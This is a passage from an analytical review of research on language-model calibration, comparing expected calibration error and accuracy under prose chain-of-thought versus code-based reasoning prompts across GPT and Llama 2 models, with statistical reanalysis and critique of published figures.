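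| | Object Counting | 0.29 | 0.02 | 59.2% | 98.0% |
| | Repeat Copy | 0.20 | 0.06 | 67.2% | 93.8% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | GSM8K | 0.05 | 0.03 | 84.0% | 82.4% |
| | GSM8K Hard | 0.13 | 0.05 | 55.2% | 62.9% |
| | Date Understanding | 0.17 | 0.13 | 61.5% | 77.2% |
| | Object Counting | 0.38 | 0.03 | 82.4% | 97.2% |
| | Repeat Copy | 0.18 | 0.16 | 56.3% | 68.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | GSM8K | 0.19 | 0.07 | 59.3% | 63.9% |
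| | GSM8K Hard | 0.07 | 0.03 | 21.5% | 40.6% |
| | Date Understanding | 0.09 | 0.18 | 66.7% | 70.2% |
| | Object Counting | 0.17 | 0.14 | 76.0% | 92.4% |
| | Repeat Copy | 0.18 | 0.23 | 40.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | GSM8K | 0.06 | 0.08 | 27.0% | 34.3% |
| | GSM8K Hard | 0.12 | 0.14 | 6.7% | 25.6% |
| | Date Understanding | 0.06 | 0.05 | 48.2% | 50.4% |
| | Object Counting | 0.08 | 0.06 | 56.4% | 81.6% |
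| | Repeat Copy | 0.11 | 0.17 | 34.4% | 53.1% |

For the OpenAI models, ECE averaged 0.178 with prose and 0.069 with code, a drop of 61%. Kabra and colleagues put the reduction at about 50%, which matches the average of the ten separate percentage reductions. The two biggest gains are on Object Counting, and one of them involves the gpt-3.5-turbo figures that may include a misprint. Without Object Counting, the average still falls from 0.139 to 0.080, so code's advantage doesn't depend on that benchmark.

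For the Llama 2 models, ECE averaged 0.113 with prose and 0.115 with code, so code made almost no difference overall. They were better calibrated than the OpenAI models with prose but worse with code. Code helped the OpenAI models so much partly because their prose answers left more room for improvement.

Code was also more accurate in 19 of the 20 pairs, which complicates the comparison because higher accuracy can lower ECE by itself. But Llama 2's ECE stayed the same even though its accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points on average.

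### How many of the differences are real?

Many of the 20 differences are small enough to be due to chance. By the earlier calculation, chance rarely produces a difference between two overconfident prompts above about 0.04 on 1,319 questions, 0.07 on Date Understanding, 0.09 on Object Counting, or 0.25 on Repeat Copy.

Six differences in favor of code are larger than this:

- both OpenAI models on Object Counting
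- both OpenAI models on GSM8K Hard
- text-davinci-003 on Date Understanding
- Llama 2 70B on GSM8K

One difference in favor of prose, for Llama 2 70B on Date Understanding, also exceeds its threshold. The other 13 differences could be due to chance, although Llama 2 70B's gain on GSM8K Hard is right at the threshold. These thresholds are rough and probably a little strict, because they assume accuracy near 50% and independent errors under the two prompts.

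None of the four Repeat Copy results passes, not even text-davinci-003's drop from 0.20 to 0.06. Without that benchmark, code has the lower ECE in 13 of 16 pairs.

The count of 15 out of 20 is weaker evidence than it looks. If neither prompt were better and the comparisons were independent, code would win at least 15 of them only about 2% of the time. But the models came from only two companies, and they all answered the same five sets of questions with the same prompts, so one flaw in a prompt could affect four comparisons at once.

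### A large gain

Code helped most on Object Counting, where text-davinci-003's ECE fell from 0.29 to 0.02. The prompts suggest that this is because the model no longer has to do the addition. In one example, the task is to count the vegetables in a list that also includes furniture. In the prose solution, the model picks out the vegetables, writes "2 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 2" and works out the total itself. In the code solution, it writes down each vegetable with its quantity, and Python adds them up. The model's prose samples mostly agreed with each other even though the most common answer was wrong on 41% of the questions, so the model must often have reached the same wrong total several times.

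Llama 2 70B's improvement on GSM8K, from 0.19 to 0.07, has a different cause. The model was underconfident in prose, judging by the entropy of its ten answers, which Kabra and colleagues also report. Entropy measures how spread out the answers are, from 0 when all ten agree to 3.32 bits when all ten differ. If five of the ten agree, it can't be above 2.16 bits, and if only four agree, it can't be above 2.52. Llama 2 70B averaged 2.24 bits in prose, so its average confidence was at most about 0.48. Its accuracy was 0.593, at least 0.11 higher.

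By the same reasoning, average confidence with code is at most 0.56, while accuracy is 63.9%. The gap of about 0.08 is slightly larger than the reported ECE of 0.07, but close enough to suggest that nearly all the remaining error was also underconfidence. Code reduced the error by making the answers less scattered, while accuracy rose by less than 5 points.

### A negligible gain

On the ordinary GSM8K problems, text-davinci-003's accuracy rose by 11 points, while its ECE fell only from 0.04 to 0.03. Both ECEs are close to the 0.035 expected from noise alone on a test of this size, so the model may have been almost perfectly calibrated under both prompts, with little room to improve. The result for gpt-3.5-turbo is similar: its ECE fell from 0.05 to 0.03.

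The advantage of code appears when the numbers get large, as they do in GSM8K Hard. With prose, text-davinci-003's ECE rose from 0.04 on GSM8K to 0.15 on GSM8K Hard, and gpt-3.5-turbo's rose from 0.05 to 0.13. With code, the increases were only 0.04 and 0.02. For these two models, code seems to protect calibration mainly on questions where a model can't reliably do the calculation in prose. (The answer key for GSM8K Hard may also favor code slightly.)

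The Llama 2 results don't follow this pattern. With prose reasoning, Llama 2 70B had an ECE of 0.19 on GSM8K and 0.07 on GSM8K Hard, probably because agreement among its answers was already low and its accuracy fell toward that level.

### A reversal

On Date Understanding, reasoning in code doubled Llama 2 70B's ECE, from 0.09 to 0.18, while its accuracy rose slightly. The model again seems underconfident, because an average entropy of 1.54 bits means that its average confidence was at most about 0.66, below its accuracy of 70.2%.

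Failed programs are one possible explanation. The solutions for this benchmark use Python's date functions, where a small mistake can stop a program from running. Kabra and colleagues don't discuss failed programs, but their formula divides by all ten samples, so a crash should lower the confidence of the majority answer even when that answer is right. A model that is worse at writing code would then appear underconfident. This would also fit Llama 2 70B's underconfidence with code on Object Counting and Repeat Copy.

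Code had the lower ECE on the same questions for the other three models, so the task isn't a poor fit for code. The reversal may also be specific to this temperature, because code had the lower ECE at all four lower temperatures the team tried with Llama 2 70B.

Underconfidence is often less harmful than overconfidence. A system that accepts only answers above a confidence threshold would reject many of Llama 2 70B's correct dates, which wastes time, but it would not accept more wrong dates than expected.

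### A wider study with different tasks

Lyu and colleagues (final version 2025) compared more prompt formats on more models. Their results fit the split between OpenAI and open models but don't show that plain code is the best format for either group.

The researchers tested eleven models: Codex, gpt-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, three sizes of Llama 2, and two versions of Mistral 7B and three of Olmo 7B, which are both small open models. They used nine sets of questions. Four, including GSM8K, contain math word problems. The others cover dates, sports, general knowledge, plans for a kitchen robot, and family relationships in short stories. They drew 40 samples per question at temperature 0.4.

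Each model answered under five prompt formats:

- a direct-answer prompt
- a CoT prompt
- a least-to-most prompt, which breaks the question into smaller ones and answers each in prose
- a code prompt in the "program of thoughts" style, which is essentially the same as PAL
- a "faithful chain-of-thought" prompt, which mixes prose and code

In the mixed format, the model writes each smaller question in prose and answers it in code. For a problem about planting trees, it might write "How many trees are there in the beginning?" as a comment, followed by the line `trees_begin = 15`. An interpreter then runs the finished program.

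The main metric was the Brier score, averaged over all nine question sets and three confidence measures: sample agreement, the gap between the two most common answers, and a measure based on entropy.

All the GPT-family models, including Codex, and the instruction-tuned Mistral scored best with the mixed format. Most of the other open models scored best with CoT. Like Kabra and colleagues' results, this suggests that OpenAI's models benefited more from code than open models did, though here the best format for OpenAI's models also included prose.

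Written reasoning of any kind improved the Brier scores of the larger models compared with direct answers. It also helped both versions of Mistral, but not the smallest Llama 2 or the Olmo models as a group. For Llama 2, the gap between direct answers and the other formats grew with model size.

### Accuracy explains much of that ranking

The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration, and accuracy varied a lot between formats. An extended version of the paper gives the averages over all nine sets for eight of the models:

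| Model | Prose (CoT) | Code | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 81.3% | 80.0% | 83.4% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 77.6% | 72.5% | 76.8% |
| GPT-4 | 88.3% | 84.4% | 90.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 56.4% | 47.4% | 50.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 66.8% | 56.9% | 62.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 82.0% | 73.6% | 77.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 73.5% | 66.5% | 71.2% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 63.6% | 60.0% | 67.1% |

Plain code was less accurate than prose for all eight models, the opposite of what Kabra and colleagues found. The choice of tasks probably explains the difference. All five of their benchmarks suit a short program, while a question such as whether Aristotle used a laptop does not.

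These differences in accuracy are large enough to affect the Brier scores. Suppose Llama 2 70B were perfectly calibrated under both prompts and, within each, reported the same confidence for every answer. Its Brier score would be 0.148 with prose, at 82.0% accuracy, and 0.194 with code, at 73.6%. The prose score would be better by 0.046 even though the model was equally well calibrated under both prompts.

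The format with the best Brier score was usually also the most accurate. The mixed format had the highest accuracy for Codex, GPT-4 and the instruction-tuned Mistral, and CoT had the highest for the other four open models in the table. The exception was gpt-3.5-turbo, which had its best Brier score with the mixed format but was slightly more accurate with CoT. Accuracy may not be the whole explanation, because Lyu and colleagues report similar trends in ECE, although ECE also tends to fall as an overconfident model becomes more accurate.

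The paper's chart of prompt formats averages over all nine sets of questions, and its tables for individual sets average over all five formats. They therefore don't show whether code was better calibrated than prose on any individual set, including GSM8K and Date Understanding, the two that Kabra and colleagues also used.

### Have newer models been tested?

A search found no direct replication on models from 2025 or 2026 at any temperature. *Code to Think, Think to Code* (2025), a survey of research on code and reasoning, still cites the original study for the claim that code often gives better calibration than prose.

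The closest later comparison is *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2025), which tested five models, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on four sets of reasoning questions. Instead of Python, the models wrote logical statements for Z3, a program that works out what follows from them.

The solver's effect on accuracy varied widely. On ProofWriter, a set of logic puzzles that state all their premises, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite was right 41% of the time in prose and 75% with the solver. On FOLIO, whose logic problems use more natural language, o3-mini dropped from 95% in prose to 50% with the solver.

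For four combinations of model and questions, the team also measured how well agreement among samples predicted whether the solver's answer was right:

| Model and questions | ECE, agreement in prose | ECE, agreement between programs |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, StrategyQA | 0.160 | 0.152 |
| DeepSeek-V3, StrategyQA | 0.287 | 0.232 |
| o3-mini, ProofWriter | 0.042 | 0.850 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, ProofWriter | 0.228 | 0.354 |

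Agreement between programs had the lower ECE on StrategyQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that take several steps to answer, but the higher ECE on ProofWriter, so neither method is consistently better calibrated.

Both columns concern the solver's answers, so the prose column doesn't measure how well prose agreement predicts the accuracy of prose answers. The value of 0.850 is also too high for ordinary sample agreement. ProofWriter questions have at most three possible answers, so the most common one always gets at least a third of the samples, and confidence and accuracy can't differ by more than two thirds. The team must have scaled or defined that confidence differently.

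For Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite on ProofWriter, agreement between programs ranked answers better than agreement in prose (AUROC of 0.74 versus 0.55), even though its ECE was worse.

*ACED* (Lu, Geng and Luo, 2026) also uses GSM8K but measures only accuracy. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model wrote 16 prose solutions to each problem, and a code-specialized version of the same size wrote 16 programs. The most common prose answer was right on 1,053 of the 1,319 problems, and the most common program output was right on 1,090. These totals are close, but many of the errors fell on different problems. The programs were right on 129 problems that the prose answers got wrong, and wrong on 92 that the prose answers got right.

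Combining the two sources, with a modified prompt for the programs, raised the total to 1,169. Agreement across formats therefore seems to provide information that agreement within one format does not. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (Saparkhan, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) also combines prose and code, and reports that two samples are enough for 78.6% of tasks. Neither result shows which format is better calibrated on its own.

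We would learn little about current models by repeating the original test on GSM8K, because their accuracy is too high to leave much room for a difference in ECE. A useful replication would need harder questions that still suit a program, such as the longer version of Object Counting, and would need to run the same model several times in each format.

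## Is the advantage of code more than higher accuracy?

Code's lower ECE may be only a side effect of its higher accuracy, because an overconfident model's ECE falls when it gets more answers right, even if its confidence stays the same. Kabra and colleagues raise this possibility and try to rule it out statistically, but probably don't succeed.

The clearest case is text-davinci-003 on Object Counting, where code raised accuracy from 59% to 98% and lowered ECE from 0.29 to 0.02. The higher accuracy alone would have lowered ECE even more, from 0.41 to 0.02, for a model that gave every answer 100% confidence under both prompts.

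### How much can accuracy change ECE by itself?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, calculate the effect for two models that differ only in accuracy. Suppose both models have average confidence c₁ in their right answers and c₀ in their wrong ones, and both are overconfident in every bin. If a is a model's accuracy, their result amounts to this:

ECE = (1 − a) × c₀ − a × (1 − c₁)

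The first term is the model's confidence in wrong answers, and the second is how far its confidence in right answers falls below 100%. Suppose average confidence is 0.95 on right answers (c₁) and 0.70 on wrong ones (c₀). Raising accuracy from 60% to 75% then lowers ECE from 0.25 to 0.14, although the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than before.

According to the formula, ECE falls by 1 − c₁ + c₀ times the rise in accuracy. Right answers normally have higher confidence than wrong ones, so this multiplier is normally below 1, and higher accuracy alone can't lower ECE by more than accuracy rises. In seven of the ten comparisons with OpenAI models, ECE fell by less than accuracy rose, so accuracy could explain the whole improvement. The three exceptions all involve gpt-3.5-turbo. On GSM8K, the difference in ECE was only 0.02, which could be noise. On GSM8K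 Hard, the two changes were nearly the same, with ECE falling by 0.08 and accuracy rising by 0.077. On Object Counting, the published figures are hard to reconcile with each other.

For an underconfident model, higher accuracy raises ECE instead. Llama 2 70B was underconfident with code on several benchmarks, so its higher accuracy may have hidden some benefit of code.

The effect is strong in practice too. Yang and colleagues compared eight pairs, each consisting of two models or two settings of the same model, on five question sets. The correlation between the difference in accuracy and the difference in ECE was −0.67.

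### Comparisons with similar accuracy

One way to reduce the problem is to look only at cases where accuracy hardly changed. Yang and colleagues found that controlling for accuracy changed the winner much less often when the two accuracies were within 10 percentage points. Six of the 20 comparisons between prose and code meet that condition:

| Model | Benchmark | Change in accuracy with code | ECE, prose | ECE, code |
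|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo | GSM8K | −1.6 points | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | GSM8K Hard | +7.7 points | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Llama 2 70B | GSM8K | +4.6 points | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Llama 2 70B | Date Understanding | +3.5 points | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Llama 2 13B | GSM8K | +7.3 points | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Llama 2 13B | Date Understanding | +2.2 points | 0.06 | 0.05 |

Code has the lower ECE in four of the six comparisons, but the average falls only from 0.097 with prose to 0.077 with code. Three of the differences are unlikely to be due to chance, and two of those favor code while one favors prose.

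Llama 2 70B's result on GSM8K is the best evidence that code can do more than raise accuracy. The model was underconfident with prose, so higher accuracy alone would have raised its ECE. Instead, its ECE fell by 0.12 with code.

### The mixed-model analysis

Kabra and colleagues tried to separate the two effects with a mixed linear model, a kind of regression with two types of effect. A fixed effect is one coefficient for all the data, such as the average change in ECE from prose to code. A random effect gives each group of results its own offset, and the model assumes that these offsets vary around 0. They treated the prompt as a fixed effect and accuracy as a random effect:

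| Models | Effect of code on ECE | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −0.103 | below 0.001 |
| Llama 2 | −0.010 | 0.961 |
| All four | −0.067 | 0.002 in the table, 0.02 in the text |

They conclude that code improves calibration overall even after controlling for accuracy, though not significantly for Llama 2.

Random effects suit categories that recur, such as benchmarks. Each benchmark appears in eight results, so an offset for Date Understanding could absorb whatever makes that benchmark unusual. Accuracy, however, is a number that differs for almost every result. If the software treated each accuracy as a group, nearly every group held a single result. The offsets would control for very little, because the model would have almost no results of equal accuracy to compare.

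The analysis may instead have let the slope for accuracy vary between groups. But unless the model also included a fixed slope, it would set the average effect of accuracy to zero, which is the point in dispute. The paper doesn't give the formula, so either version is possible.

The adjustment seems to have made little difference. For the OpenAI models, the unadjusted difference in average ECE between code and prose is −0.109, almost the same as the adjusted −0.103. For all four models, the adjusted effect of −0.067 is larger in magnitude than the unadjusted difference of −0.054.

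The more usual approach is to make accuracy a fixed effect as well. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* does something similar for image classifiers: it fits a line that predicts calibration from the error rate, then checks which models do better or worse than the line predicts. Here are two regressions of this kind on the published OpenAI figures, with and without the doubtful comparison:

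| Estimated effect of code on ECE | All ten comparisons | Without gpt-3.5-turbo on Object Counting |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | −0.109 | −0.082 |
| Adjusted for accuracy across all results | −0.105 | −0.053 |
| Adjusted for the change in accuracy within each pair | −0.057 | −0.020 |

The last row is the fairest of the three because it compares each model with itself on the same benchmark. It estimates how much ECE would change if accuracy stayed the same. Both estimates still show lower ECE for code, but their margins of error are about 0.14 and 0.09, so neither is distinguishable from 0. One doubtful comparison also accounts for half or more of the adjusted advantage in each regression.

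These regressions are crude because they use at most ten pairs of results and assume that ECE changes linearly with accuracy, which isn't true if some results are overconfident and others underconfident. But they are enough to show that the original analysis doesn't settle the question.

### What can the count of 15 out of 20 show?

A sign test, which ignores the size of the differences, gives this count a p-value of about 0.04. That is double the 2% mentioned earlier because the test also counts equally lopsided results in favor of prose.

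Both figures treat the comparisons as independent, although the comparisons share models and benchmarks. If we average over the models first, code has the lower ECE on all five benchmarks, which gives a p-value of 0.06, the lowest possible with five results. If we average over the benchmarks instead, code has the lower ECE for three of the four models, which gives a p-value of 0.63. The count therefore gives little reason to expect the same result from a different model.

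Several of the wins are by only 0.01 or 0.02, and a second run could easily reverse them. This weakens the sign test more than the small size of Repeat Copy does, since leaving out that benchmark lowers the p-value to 0.02.

Even a convincing count would show only that ECE was lower with code. It wouldn't show whether accuracy was the reason.

### Figures that are hard to reconcile

For gpt-3.5-turbo on Object Counting, the published figures for prose prompts are an ECE of 0.38, an accuracy of 82.4% and an average entropy of 0.59 bits. As explained earlier, an ECE this high at this accuracy requires a lot of underconfidence. Nakkiran and colleagues describe underconfidence with chain-of-thought prompts on GSM8K, where the most common answer is almost always right but makes up only a weak plurality of the samples. But answers that scattered would give an entropy higher than 0.59 bits.

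The share of samples that disagree with the most common answer is at most half the entropy in bits, so the model's average confidence must have been at least 0.70. If its right and wrong answers had the same average confidence, ECE could be at most 0.37. To reach 0.38, the model would have to be more confident, on average, in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

That is possible but strange, and one of the figures may be a misprint. The neighboring cell of the table, for code on GSM8K, has the same accuracy of 82.40%, which may be a coincidence. Readers can check the paper's reliability plot for this benchmark. Heavily used bins should be well above the diagonal if the model is severely underconfident, and below it if the model's true accuracy is much lower.

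The same model's code results on GSM8K Hard have a similar problem. An average entropy of 2.43 bits means average confidence was at most about 0.43. Accuracy was 62.9%, so ECE should be at least 0.20, but the table gives 0.05. The figures would be consistent if the entropies for prose and code had been swapped. In that case, the model was underconfident with prose, and higher accuracy couldn't explain its better calibration with code.

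The published version added results for Llama 2 13B at lower sampling temperatures, and these have clearer problems. At temperature 0.1, all eight figures for GSM8K Hard match those for GSM8K, apart from rounding. One of them is a prose accuracy of 30.25%, although the model got only about 10% of the hard questions right at temperature 0.3. Someone almost certainly copied the column by mistake. At temperature 0.3, the table lists entropies of 79.04 and 63.78 for Date Understanding, but ten samples can't have an entropy above 3.32 bits.

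These errors don't affect the 20 main comparisons, which used temperature 1.0. They slightly affect a broader claim in the paper's conclusion, that code did better in 82.5% of cases across temperatures. That figure matches the results in the preprint by Kabra and colleagues, where code had the lower ECE in 33 of 40 comparisons. With the added results for the smaller model, the count is 48 of 60, or 80%, and one of those 48 comes from the copied column.

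### How to separate the two effects

A fair comparison would give the code and prose prompts the same questions, number of samples and temperature. It would calculate confidence the same way for both, with the same rule for programs that crash and prose with no readable answer. The solved examples should cover the same problems and contain no mistakes, unlike the Date Understanding example whose prose solution was a day off. Each format also needs several prompts and several runs, so that one badly worded prompt or lucky run doesn't determine the result.

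The simplest way to control for accuracy is to compare the two formats on questions where they are about equally accurate. It is better to do this by testing both formats on the same large pool of questions and reporting the results separately for tasks where the accuracies are close. Using longer lists for code than for prose on Object Counting might also equalize accuracy, but the two formats would then be tested on different questions.

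The paired bootstrap described earlier can then measure the uncertainty, since apparent reversals can be noise. When Yang and colleagues controlled for accuracy, it changed which model was better calibrated in 265 of 720 comparisons, but only 122 of these reversals appeared in at least 95% of their 2,000 resampled sets.

One way to compare models with different accuracies is to reweight the answers. If one model has accuracy a and the other has a lower accuracy b, Yang and colleagues multiply the weight of the more accurate model's right answers by b/a and the weight of its wrong answers by (1 − b)/(1 − a), so that its weighted accuracy is also b.

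They applied this to the stated confidence of Llama 3.1 on TriviaQA. The 70-billion-parameter model was right 79.1% of the time with an ECE of 0.189, and the 8-billion-parameter model was right 59.9% of the time with an ECE of 0.299. After reweighting, the larger model's ECE was 0.295, so its calibration advantage almost disappeared.

Reweighting works badly when one accuracy is very high. With code, text-davinci-003 got only about five of the 250 Object Counting questions wrong. Lowering its accuracy to the 59% it had with prose would mean giving each wrong answer a weight of about 20, so those five answers would make up 41% of the total weight. The result would be about as precise as one from 29 equally weighted answers. If the model were certain of all 250 answers, its reweighted ECE would be 0.41, worse than the 0.29 for prose.

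A more basic objection is that reweighting can also make a calibrated model look miscalibrated. A model that always reports 0.98 and is right 98% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but reweighting it to 59% accuracy gives it an ECE of 0.39, which penalizes it for being confident in answers that were mostly right. Yang and colleagues recommend reweighted ECE as the default measure for comparing models, but it is safer as a check alongside ordinary ECE. In another comparison, they use only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. This makes the accuracies equal, but it also selects questions by their outcome, so a calibrated model may look miscalibrated on them.

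Recalibrating each format separately avoids this problem. Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, recommend it for image classifiers. They split the test set randomly in half, adjust the confidences for each half using the other half, and average the scores over five such splits. Recalibration can change which method looks better. In one of their tests, averaging predictions over altered copies of each image made a group of networks score worse before recalibration but better after it.

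To recalibrate sample agreement, researchers could replace each level of agreement with the accuracy at that level in the other half of the questions. Suppose that when all ten samples agree, prose answers are right 80% of the time and code answers 95%. After recalibration, unanimous prose answers get a confidence of about 0.80 and unanimous code answers about 0.95. Both formats should then have an ECE close to 0, apart from noise. If code's only advantage was that its raw agreement was closer to its accuracy, this simple correction gives prose the same benefit.

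Any remaining difference is in how well agreement separates right answers from wrong ones, which ECE can't measure. In *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Chidambaram and Ge (2024) show that trivial adjustments can make a method look among the best unless researchers report an overall score such as log-likelihood along with calibration and accuracy. Log-likelihood doesn't suit raw sample agreement, because a single wrong answer with confidence 1 sends it to negative infinity. The Brier score stays finite, and its resolution term measures the separation directly.

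AUROC is useful here too, but Ashukha and colleagues warn against comparing it directly between models, because each model has its own set of wrong answers. The same problem applies to comparing prose with code. An interpreter removes arithmetic slips, which are easy to detect from disagreement because they tend to vary from sample to sample. The remaining errors may be misreadings that every program repeats. Code could then have a lower AUROC than prose even if its agreement was just as informative on questions that both formats got wrong. In practice, it is more useful to discard the same share of least confident answers from each format and compare the accuracy of the rest, because this counts both the errors that code prevents and those that agreement helps to catch.

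## Why might agreement between programs track correctness?

Kabra and colleagues think that programs agree because a model has less freedom in code than in prose, so its samples are more alike and their answers converge (the format explanation). Alternatively, programs might agree because the Python interpreter removes arithmetic errors, which in prose scatter the samples among wrong answers (the execution explanation). Tests that separate the two explanations suggest that execution accounts for most of the gain in accuracy, but they don't measure calibration.

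### Programs share a structure

When Kabra and colleagues read the programs, they found the same three parts in each: the model sets some variables, calculates, and returns the result. In one of their examples, glasses cost $5 each, every second glass costs 60% of that, and someone buys 16. A shortened version of the program is:

```
glasses = 16
full_price = 5

reduced_price = full_price * 0.6
pairs = glasses // 2
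total = pairs * (full_price + reduced_price)

return total
```

The samples' opening and closing lines hardly vary, so most of the differences are in the middle. Kabra and colleagues add that there are many ways to get a problem wrong, while correct solutions tend to resemble each other. If so, samples that look alike are more likely to be right.

Gao and colleagues saw a similar regularity when they compared prose and code solutions to 20 questions about a row of colored objects. In prose, the model called the rightmost object the fifth item, the third item or the last item, depending on the question. In code, it almost always wrote `objects[-1]`. The model also tended to assign low probability to numbers, positions and object names in prose, but typically assigned high probability to the corresponding code.

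### Measuring how much the samples vary

Kabra and colleagues measured variation in two ways. To measure similarity, they used a small language model to turn each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then averaged the cosine similarity between each pair of responses. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, and the published scores are the averages multiplied by 100. For example, three samples with pairwise similarities of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.92 score 95.

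Answer entropy depends only on the final answers:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of samples that give answer i. In the earlier bagel example, seven programs printed 8, two printed 38 and one printed 20. The three terms are 0.36, 0.46 and 0.33, so the entropy is about 1.16 bits. If all three wrong programs had printed 38, the entropy would be 0.88 bits, although the confidence would still be 0.7.

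Two programs can be very similar and still give different answers. In the bakery problem, a program that adds the returned loaves and one that subtracts them differ by a single character, but they print 74 and 62. Programs also share Python syntax, which probably raises their similarity even when their reasoning differs.

If the format explanation is right, the format with the lower ECE should usually have more similar samples and lower entropy. At temperature 1.0, it has more similar samples in 15 of the 20 comparisons, lower entropy in 18, and both in 14. Kabra and colleagues describe this as almost all settings, which is generous. The table gives some examples, with the prose figure before the code figure:

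| Model and benchmark | Similarity | Entropy (bits) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003, GSM8K | 90.5, 97.8 | 1.27, 0.79 | 0.04, 0.03 |
| Llama 2 70B, GSM8K | 72.2, 92.4 | 2.24, 1.92 | 0.19, 0.07 |
| Llama 2 70B, Date Understanding | 86.9, 82.2 | 1.44, 1.54 | 0.09, 0.18 |
| Llama 2 13B, GSM8K | 76.6, 93.3 | 2.83, 2.49 | 0.06, 0.08 |
| Llama 2 70B, GSM8K Hard | 92.3, 74.3 | 2.85, 2.17 | 0.07, 0.03 |

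On Date Understanding, code did worse and the programs were also less alike, which fits the explanation. The smaller Llama's result on GSM8K doesn't fit, because its programs were much more alike but its calibration was slightly worse.

On GSM8K Hard, the larger Llama's programs were better calibrated than its prose but had a much lower reported similarity score, probably because the two similarity scores were swapped. At temperature 0.7, the scores are 83.3 for prose and 97.3 for code. Lowering the temperature makes samples more alike, so the prose score should not have dropped from 92.3 to 83.3. The smaller Llama's scores on the same questions at temperature 1.0 are 74.0 for prose and 92.3 for code, which also suggests a swap.

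A more basic problem is that low entropy is nearly the same as high confidence. More agreement improves calibration only if the model was underconfident. That was true of Llama 2 70B on GSM8K, so the format explanation could work there. But text-davinci-003 was overconfident in prose on Object Counting. Code raised its agreement further, with entropy falling from 0.36 to 0.02 bits, which alone would have worsened its calibration. Its ECE fell because the answers became correct, and greater similarity doesn't explain that.

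### The interpreter removes arithmetic errors

Code can increase agreement even if the model reasons equally well in both formats. In one GSM8K Hard question, a robe takes 2,287,720 bolts of blue fiber and half that much white fiber, for a total of 3,431,580. Suppose eight of ten samples in each format plan the calculation correctly, and the other two double the blue fiber instead of halving it. Suppose also that three of the eight prose samples with correct plans each make a different addition error.

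| Answer | Prose samples | Code samples |
|---|---|---|
| 3,431,580 (right) | 5 | 8 |
| 6,863,160 (misreading) | 2 | 2 |
| Three other totals | 1 each | 0 |
| **Confidence** | **0.5** | **0.8** |
| **Entropy** | **1.96 bits** | **0.72 bits** |

The most common answer is right in both formats. If this happened on every question, the model would be underconfident by 0.5 in prose but only 0.2 in code.

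Arithmetic errors can also repeat. *Large Language Model Cascades with Mixture of Thought Representations for Cost-efficient Reasoning* (Yue, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which furniture costs $1,350 plus six payments of $350, or $3,450 in total. gpt-3.5-turbo got $3,150 under two different prose prompts. Running the calculation in an interpreter removes both repeated errors like this, which make a model overconfident, and scattered ones, which make it underconfident.

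### Every program can be wrong in the same way

Running a program through an interpreter can't correct a misreading of the problem. In another example from Yue and colleagues, two brothers sell lemonade for $10 a gallon. Each gallon costs them $3 for lemons and $2 for sugar, and they make a profit of $25, so they must have sold five gallons and spent $15 on lemons. Under both prose prompts, gpt-3.5-turbo instead divided the profit by the selling price, got 2.5 gallons, and answered $7.50.

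The model avoided this mistake when it wrote a program. But if ten programs had all divided 25 by 10, they would all have printed 7.5, with confidence 1.0 and entropy 0. If the model had reasoned in prose, a few arithmetic errors would have lowered the confidence in this wrong answer.

The interpreter can therefore make calibration worse. Suppose a model interprets each question the same way in all ten samples, and three of the ten prose samples each contain a different arithmetic error. Its confidence is 0.7 on every question in prose and 1.0 in code. Accuracy is the same in both formats, because the most common answer is wrong only when the model misreads the question.

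| Questions misread | Accuracy | ECE, prose | ECE, code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 15% | 85% | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 20% | 80% | 0.10 | 0.20 |

In this example, code is better calibrated only if the model misreads fewer than 15% of the questions.

Models tend to repeat the same wrong answers. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied sets of samples whose most common answer was wrong, including the GPT-4.1 data that Ding analyzed. For each question, they used other sets of samples to estimate how often the model gave each wrong answer. They then simulated independent samples with those frequencies and checked how much of the real agreement this reproduced.

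For the GPT-4.1 models, the simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME, a mathematics competition. For five open Qwen and Gemma models, it reproduced essentially all of it. When Zhang and colleagues instead spread the GPT-4.1 models' wrong answers evenly, the simulation reproduced only 34% to 55%. Much of the agreement therefore comes from a stable preference for particular wrong answers, which drawing more samples from the same prompt won't correct. They also cite Tan and colleagues' finding that larger models don't make such repeated errors less often.

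### Code without an interpreter, and prose with a calculator

The two explanations make different predictions about code that no interpreter runs. If format is what matters, such code should still do better than prose. Li, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Chain of Code*, tested this with text-davinci-003. They had the model write code, then either ran it in Python or asked the model to work out the result. The table gives accuracy:

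| Method | GSM8K | Object Counting | Date Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 16% | 30% | 61% |
| Prose | 63% | 82% | 84% |
| Code, run by Python | 71% | 98% | 59% |
| Code, traced step by step by the model | 45% | 57% | 66% |
| Code, result given by the model at once | 22% | 50% | 57% |

Without Python to run it, code was less accurate than prose on all three benchmarks. Gao and colleagues had similarly found that Codex solved far fewer GSM8K problems when it had to work out the output of its own programs.

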